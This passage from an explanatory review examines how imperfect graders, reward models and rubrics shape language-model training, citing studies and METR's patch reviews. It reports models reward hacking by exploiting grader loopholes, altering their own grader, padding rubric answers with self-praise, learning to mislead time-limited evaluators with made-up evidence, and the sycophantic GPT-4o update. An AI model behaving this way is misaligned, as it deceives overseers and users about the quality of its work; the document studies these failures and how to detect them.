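Suppose that 2 of the 80 wrong attempts are of a kind that the grader always passes, and that it treats the others as before. The overall false-pass rate rises only from 10% to about 12%, so a + b is still far below 1 and the formula predicts that the model will learn.

What follows assumes that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by that kind's average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Real training takes smaller and less even steps, but Rad and colleagues describe it with equations of a similar form, in which kinds of attempt that earn above-average reward become more common.

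| Round | Correct | Wrong, always passes | Other wrong | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 65% | 7% | 28% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | under 1% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 30 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.97 |
| 40 | 13% | 87% | 0% | 0.99 |

For three rounds the model improves almost as it would if the grader's errors were random. By then training has removed nearly all the wrong attempts that the grader usually catches, so most of the remaining ones are of the kind it always passes. The false-pass rate has risen to 97%, a + b is above 1, and accuracy starts to fall. The mean reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

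The faulty kind takes over here because the grader sometimes fails correct work, which gives the faulty kind a slight advantage. If it never did (b = 0), both would earn a reward every time and neither would displace the other. The model would then stop improving at about 91% correct. That level depends on the starting shares. If the faulty kind began twice as common as correct work, it would end up as two-thirds of all attempts.

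The shares also show when a fault in the grader does no harm. If the model never produces the kind of attempt that the grader wrongly rewards, that kind's share stays at zero and training can't reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a model too weak to produce the faulty pattern cannot exploit it. A grader that was adequate for a weak model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly. They deliberately introduced faults into the grader. With the accurate grader, the models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

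Random errors mostly delayed learning, as in earlier studies. A grader that consistently failed correct answers written in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. In an extreme version, the grader failed every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both later improved at arithmetic.

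Consistent false passes did more damage. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word and mostly still reasoned correctly, but they stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they learned to write text that looked like code, followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 85.6% with the accurate grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

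Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded pattern was at the start and whether it tended to occur with correct work. A pattern that occurred with wrong answers caused collapse if it was common at the start, but usually faded if it was rare, because correct work became dominant before the pattern could spread.

The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. In another version, the grader accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. When the researchers changed it to accept close answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, probably because it pushed the models consistently towards either overestimates or underestimates.

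### Reward hacking in less artificial settings

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check for it. They also said that models had become better at avoiding it over the past year.

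Not every flaw in a grader teaches a model to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose ordinary tests were too weak. About 9% of attempts earned a reward because of the weak tests, and close to half of those programs were actually wrong. But wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the success rate on separate problems hardly fell. The faults were concentrated in particular tasks, which a developer could have identified before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the undeserved reward.

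In other reported cases, training did reinforce the flaw. On a set of logic puzzles, models were supposed to find a general rule, but the grader checked only whether the individual cases came out right. Models learned to list the cases instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. From about step 250 of training, the reward and the true quality of the answers diverged. The grader was accurate in the sense that it never made a mistake about the cases, but it tested something easier than the skill the developers wanted.

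The worst results come from settings where the model can alter the grader and so get its own work marked correct. In one experiment, a small model was altering the grader in 99.9% of its attempts by the end of training, and its real success rate was 1.2%. Models did this most readily when they could rarely earn a reward honestly, so very hard tasks may carry the greatest risk.

A model can also learn to hack its grader from another model. Researchers trained six models on another model's worked examples, in 1.2% of which that model had hacked its grader. Two of the six began to do the same within 100 steps of further training, while the other four did it rarely or not at all. To find out what a model learned, a reader may therefore need to examine the graders of the models it imitated as well as its own.

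Hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not regard these figures as robust. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator treated cheating.

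### Training with rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model appeared to learn from meaningless feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500.

| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| For the correct answer | 29.1 |
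| For the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| For a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| At random, half the time | 21.4 |
| For putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which are unrelated to the quality of the work, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from the correct answer key. The result depended heavily on the model, as Shao and colleagues found when they repeated the training with eight others. General-purpose Qwen models also improved with most of the faulty rewards, but Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

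Shao and colleagues start their explanation with a habit that the Qwen mathematics model already had. It often reasoned in Python code, though it could not run any, and was right 60.9% of the time when it did, compared with 28.0% otherwise. Training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%, even with faulty rewards. The training method limits how much one update can change a probability, and they show that this limit has an uneven effect that can strengthen already common habits even when the rewards are uninformative.

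Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had seen the test before. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model could not complete any problem word for word in a newer set. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in its training text. On these, only correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model's ability.

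That is strong evidence that memory inflated the original result, but memory may not explain all of it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that faulty rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the studies used different prompts, and that small changes in the prompt greatly affect how well Qwen's mathematics models do before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports effects of random rewards in an OLMo model. In one test, the prompts were strings of random tokens, and adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the results. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled.

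How much to trust the model depends on what caused the gain. If training brought out a useful way of reasoning that the model had learned from its pretraining text, its judgment might be good on new problems too. If training brought out stored answers, the gain would disappear on new problems. Shao and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation. On a 2025 competition written after the models' training data ended, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

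A rise in test scores after training is therefore weak evidence that the grader taught the model anything. The dispute also weakens the result about reversing 40% of the verdicts, which came from a Qwen model and MATH-500 too. The problem is widespread, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Comparing training with an accurate grader to training with a random one, on problems written after the model's training data ended, would give much better evidence.

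### Misleading feedback while a model is in use

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared clean, corrupted and absent feedback in models that use tools. The experiment involved no training, and the feedback was what a search or calculator returned while the model worked on a question.

Everything else stayed the same across the three conditions. In the main test, a model answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

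| Model | Accurate search results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did far worse with misleading results than with no results, because they abandoned answers they could have given from memory. The smaller model recovered to 39.1 when the early results were misleading but the later ones were accurate. Prompting the models to be sceptical helped only modestly. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

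The experiment affects how far to rely on a model whose work includes running searches or tests, because a faulty tool can make even a well-trained model misjudge a particular case. It does not show that bad feedback in training is worse than none, since a model in training adjusts its weights over thousands of attempts instead of reading a few results.

### When a verifiable domain is not kind

The training experiments broadly support Hogarth and colleagues' view that random noise does not make an environment wicked, unless errors are so frequent that wrong work earns more reward than correct work. A verifiable domain is not kind if the grader consistently passes a certain type of wrong work and the model produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. It is also not kind if the grader accurately checks a property other than the one the user cares about, as with the logic puzzles.

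The same domain can therefore be kind for one model and wicked for another, depending on which grader the developer used and which loopholes the model found. Knowing that a model was trained on code with automatic tests is not enough to tell whether its training environment was kind.

A single accuracy figure is also not enough to show what the grader rewarded, particularly if the developer measured it before training. In the worked example, the false-pass rate rose from 12% to 97% in three rounds, although nobody changed the grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers measure both error rates on the model's own attempts at the start and end of training, and track a more accurate grader's scores alongside the training reward. If the training reward rises while the more accurate score stays flat or falls, the model is probably exploiting a flaw.

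Few users will be able to get these figures, but they can run a smaller version of the test by asking an expert to closely examine 60 pieces of the model's work that passed the automatic check. If the expert finds no errors, the true share of faulty work among the passes is probably below about 5%. Faults tend to cluster in certain tasks, so it is better to sample each type of task separately than to take all 60 from the most common one.

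If the expert does find a shortcut, the model may still be reliable on tasks where that shortcut isn't available. But fixing the grader may not remove the habit. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty grader with an accurate one. In the milder cases, using the accurate grader at every tenth step restored most of the progress, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty grader rewarded, now alongside correct reasoning.

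## Checking what human and model graders rewarded

Open-ended work such as a care plan, a legal memo or a short story has no answer key, so developers need another way to score it in training. They can ask people to choose between two outputs and train a model to predict those choices, or they can have a model judge the work, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria for a good answer). All these grades are opinions, and whether they teach good judgment depends on what the grader was able to notice.

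### Preferences and reward models

Preference training needs far more grades than people can supply, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would pick. The reward model gives each answer a score. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

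P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that A is chosen is 0.73. Scores of 9 and 8 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers.

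The formula measures whether raters approve of an answer, not whether it is correct. Suppose 73 out of 100 raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model will learn to score the wrong answer about one point higher, and adding 10,000 more raters of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. Hogarth and colleagues call this kind of systematic mismatch wicked.

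*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how highly it is scored by a reward model that imitates that approval. Training directly raises the reward model's score, but correctness and human approval may or may not rise with it. In earlier experiments summarised in *RubricArmor* (2026), training against a reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a second "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality.

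### Errors that raters miss

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, 30 contain errors that raters notice, and 10 contain errors that they miss. If training eliminates only the 30 answers with noticeable errors, 60 of the remaining 70 are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to about 86%. But raters would miss every error that remains, so asking the same kind of person to check an answer no longer helps.

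Wen and colleagues found a worse result, in which approval rose while accuracy barely changed. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the questions, one based on people's evaluations of arguments in the same task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

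The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
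|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns count only the problems that both versions got wrong, which makes the comparison fair. After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and defended its wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs could pass. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the ones written before training, but still made more mistakes.

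When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. Both models were small and are now old, and specialists with more time might have caught more errors. The programming result is also better evidence about weak tests than about human ratings, although passing the two tests matched the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators matched each other.

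Suppose half of all answers are right and readers approve 80% of the right ones. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being right. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 55%, little better than the 50% chance for an answer no one has checked.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. Preference training increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test set about marketplaces, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

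### Flattery and the April 2025 update

Raters may also reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews evidence that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. It also summarises a mathematical analysis of when training turns this preference into sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Roughly, training increases agreement if the agreeing answers the model already writes get a higher average reward than its other answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a training method that prevents this increase while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

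The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One of several changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

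OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward. If users approve of flattery in training, they will probably approve of it in a trial too. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can rate advice within seconds but may take months to find out whether it was good.

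OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI does say a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ratings may help find failures even when high ratings are poor evidence of quality.

### What persuasion implies about approval

Approval is even weaker evidence if the model is more persuasive than the people a rater usually deals with. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model or a person. The models shifted participants' views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters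 had helped choose the issues and had prepared in advance. In a separate experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

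The participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Raters who reward answers that seem informative may therefore reward false claims along with true ones.

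The researchers had told the models to persuade, and the participants were giving their views on policy, not checking facts. A specialist with time and sources would probably notice more. The effect on attitudes also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. But the result still matters to anyone who judges a model's answer, especially a long one, by how convincing it sounds.

### Rubrics based on specialist knowledge

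One response to these problems is to have graders check each answer against a rubric, a list of specific criteria, instead of asking which answer they prefer. HealthBench (OpenAI, 2025) uses rubrics for testing, with 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them for training. A model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer in view. A judge model then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

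In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table applies a slightly shortened version of the rubric to two imagined answers.

| Criterion | Weight | "780 mEq", with full working | "150 mEq over four hours", with no explanation |
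|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | First half only | Not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Says the deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
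| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The short correct answer scores 0.36. A strict judge would give the overdose answer 0.32, but a judge that accepts half of the calculation criterion would give it 0.45. Training would then favour a dose about five times too high over the right one. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of 10.

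With this version, a small model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than when the judge graded without a rubric. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench cases, a model trained without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%. The score rose to 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers, 34.8% with rubrics written by people, and 35.9% with rubrics based on reference answers. The expertise in a reference answer therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes the rubric.

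GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain may have come from learning what that judge scores highly. This is less of a concern for the 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that supplement an answer key by penalising faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

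### Testing model judges against specialists

A developer can check a judge model by having specialists grade the same answers. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese online medical consultations, reports that on 200 cases with 1,797 criteria, three judge models agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

Other results depend heavily on the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians on 91% of scores for a set of emergency cases, while physicians agreed with each other on 88%. On a set of diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini reached 68%. No base model matched the agreement between physicians on every one of the five tasks.

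Agreement can also vary by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judge models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges helped only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion, since a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be poor at assessing whether a treatment is safe.

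Model judges have their own biases and may favour the answer they see first, a longer answer, or one from their own model family. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that answer order hardly affects the five 2026 judges it tested, but length still biases all of them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds almost no length bias in 21 judges, while in *Judging the Judges* (2026) most models preferred longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. The studies use different tests, so a developer can't assume that a result for one judge holds for another.

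Judges also share mistakes, which may explain why combining them helps so little. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a study of rubric grading that looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a specialised judge. In those cases, about 96% of the verdicts from general language models repeated Jev's error.

### When training exploits a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and science questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, as the training judge, agreed with the majority of the three on 82.9% of the criteria for medical answers from before training.

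As with automatic graders, a figure from before training poorly predicted what the judge would later reward. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited the model with satisfying. On medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these credits at first and 65% later. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was the one in the bicarbonate example, where the judge credits a two-part criterion when the answer meets only one part.

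A better judge solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, three stronger models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76% and 23%. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. But the evidence is correlational, and the rubric-free verdicts came from models, which may have their own biases.

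Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the bias themselves, so they knew what to look for. They gave a small model a bonus for features unrelated to quality, such as praising its own answer, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs. With the bonus for self-praise, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. The model found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers.

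*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this without knowing the bias in advance. A developer scores the model's answers throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge always scores too high by the same amount, its curve shifts up but keeps its shape. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. The method can miss errors that both judges share. *Rubric Dropout* also proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, while *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty criteria before training.

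### Telling real feedback from the author's opinion

A rubric gives real feedback to the extent that its scores depend on something other than its author's taste. In the bicarbonate example, arithmetic settles whether the formula gives 780 mEq, and patient data can show whether a smaller first dose is safer. But the requirement to show the calculation reflects the author's view of what a good answer looks like. Someone assessing a rubric can add up the weight of the criteria that outside evidence could settle.

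It also helps to have several specialists write rubrics independently and check whether the rubrics rank the same answers alike. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians' rubrics agreed only moderately when ranking the output of a tool that writes medical notes. The typical correlation between two rankings was 0.38 to 0.57, which means two clinicians' rubrics would put about 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties. The scores therefore depended a good deal on who wrote the rubric. Rubrics written by a model agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other in the first four experiments, but about as much in the last three.

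A developer can also change one important detail in a good answer, such as the dose, and see whether the score falls. Gunjal and colleagues ran a similar test with edited versions of answers that practitioners had approved. Rubrics helped models of every size prefer the original when acting as judges, and helped small models most. Another test is to ask specialists to compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison using models instead of specialists. If specialists prefer the earlier answers, the rubric has left out something they care about.

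Whether models or doctors score higher can depend on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beats physicians on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's own new benchmark, even when the physicians have unlimited time and internet access. In *MedRealMM*, physicians with plenty of time and reference materials scored higher than the strongest model. The two benchmarks use different cases, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither result shows whose advice would leave patients healthier.

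Specialists can also agree and be wrong, just as averaging the judgments of Goldberg's clinicians could not correct a misconception they all shared. The strongest test is therefore to compare rubric scores with later outcomes. A hospital could score a few hundred old discharge plans and check whether patients with higher-scoring plans returned less often, after allowing for how ill they were. Moral advice has no comparable outcome to check, so a rubric can show at most that its authors agree.

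## Comparing the training tasks with the task at hand

Even if a grader scores every training task correctly, the model may still be unprepared for a different task. The next step is therefore to compare the training tasks with the task at hand. Hogarth and colleagues distinguish six ways in which the learning setting (L) can relate to the target setting (T).

### Six relations between learning and use

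The middle column uses the paper's example of a personnel manager who predicts how applicants will perform from their test scores. The last column applies the paper's scheme to language models. Its examples are not from the paper, which is about people.

| Relation | The personnel manager | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| A. L and T match | Test scores predict performance perfectly | The model practises sums from a generator with a perfect grader, then solves more sums from the same generator |
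| B. L and T match except for random error | Test scores predict performance loosely | The same, but the answer key has typing errors scattered at random |
| C. L lacks part of T | The firm hired only high scorers, so the manager never saw how low scorers perform | The model practises on bugs for which someone has written tests, then has to fix every kind of bug |
| D. T lacks part of L | The local university has lowered its standards, so high scorers no longer apply, and the manager doesn't know | The model practises on customer questions of every difficulty, but the company then installs a script that answers the easy ones |
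| E. L and T overlap, but something systematic distorts L | The firm gave its hires excellent mentors, who raised their performance | Practice tasks come with precise instructions and working tools, while real requests are vague |
| F. L and T have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | The grader rewarded tidy formatting, and a user relies on the model to judge whether a drug dose is safe |

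Hogarth and colleagues count A and B as kind and the other four as wicked, although they say kindness varies by degree. They also use E for mixtures of C and D. A coding model could easily be in several of these situations at once.

Some mismatches are easier to deal with than others. In D, the model has practised on the hard questions, so its judgment about each one may be as good as before, but the user wrongly expects the old success rate. If the model answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are easy, its overall rate is 77.5%. Once the script takes over the easy ones, the rate falls to 60%. A company that kept separate records for each difficulty could have predicted this. In E, users can remove part of the mismatch by writing clearer instructions.

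C is harder to correct because the training record contains no information about the missing cases. People often assume that what they have seen is representative. Hogarth and colleagues point out that it is unclear, even in theory, how to adjust for observations known to be missing.

### Work that never entered training

Relation C matters most for models trained against automatic checks. This kind of training includes only tasks that a machine can score, and the tasks it leaves out probably differ in other ways too. METR's *Research Update* (2025) notes that software tasks with many tests may have a clearer scope than ordinary software tasks.

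Suppose tests can check 40% of a team's work, and a model gets 80% of that part right. The team knows nothing about the other 60%. If the model gets all of it wrong, its overall success rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. If it gets all of it right, the overall rate is 92%. In general, if s is the share of the work that tests can check and a is the model's accuracy on that share, overall accuracy lies between:

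s × a and s × a + (1 − s)

This range is 1 − s wide however precisely the team measures a, so testing the model on another 10,000 checkable tasks would not narrow it. Examining a small sample of the other work would narrow it. If a specialist looks at 50 randomly chosen pieces of that work and accepts 30, the estimate for that part is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The estimate for all the work is then 68%, give or take about 8 points.

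Information can also be missing from tasks the model did practise. Hogarth and colleagues describe managers who notice when an employee falls short of an assignment but can't see how much more the employee could have done. A test suite has the same limitation, because it gives equal scores to a program that barely works and an excellent one. Training then makes both kinds of program more likely, regardless of which a user would prefer.

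Learners' own choices can also limit the information they get. A manager who abandons a new process after a bad first result never finds out whether it would have worked the second time. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, and something similar could happen to a model during reinforcement learning. If the model's first few attempts at an approach fail, training makes that approach less likely, and the model may stop trying it before learning to do it well.

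### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software provides a well-documented example of relation C. The people in charge of an open-source project, its maintainers, review each proposed change (a patch, or pull request) and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. They consider whether the patch works and whether others will be able to read, test and build on it.

In a 2025 study, METR compared automatic tests with a review of the whole patch. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the original developer's tests. It passed all of these tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points, 95% confidence interval).

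METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. The table shows the faults they found, and one patch can have several.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
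| Errors in formatting or similar conventions | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the maintainer. These were rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have strict standards, and a small company might have accepted some of the rejected code.

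For the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. All three projects are in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed its tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, to measure how strict and consistent the maintainers were. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

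The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. They rated the average one as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. METR adjusted for the human acceptance rate by dividing each model's rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their average pass rate on the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that maintainers accepted slightly under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests, which seems fairly safe because, in a small check of 27 issues, the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one.

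METR also estimated each model's time horizon, first with the tests as the standard of success and then with the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Reviewed patches that had passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
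| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR trusts the large difference between the last two columns but not the exact number of minutes, because the benchmark contains too narrow a range of task lengths.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

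Maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models, because METR's earlier review had found that fault in every passing patch. But each model had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage, since human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. The adjusted gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that person's taste may explain part of the difference.

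The benchmark has also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions have appeared in models' training data. Contamination would raise pass rates, but it might also raise acceptance if a model reproduced the original human fix.

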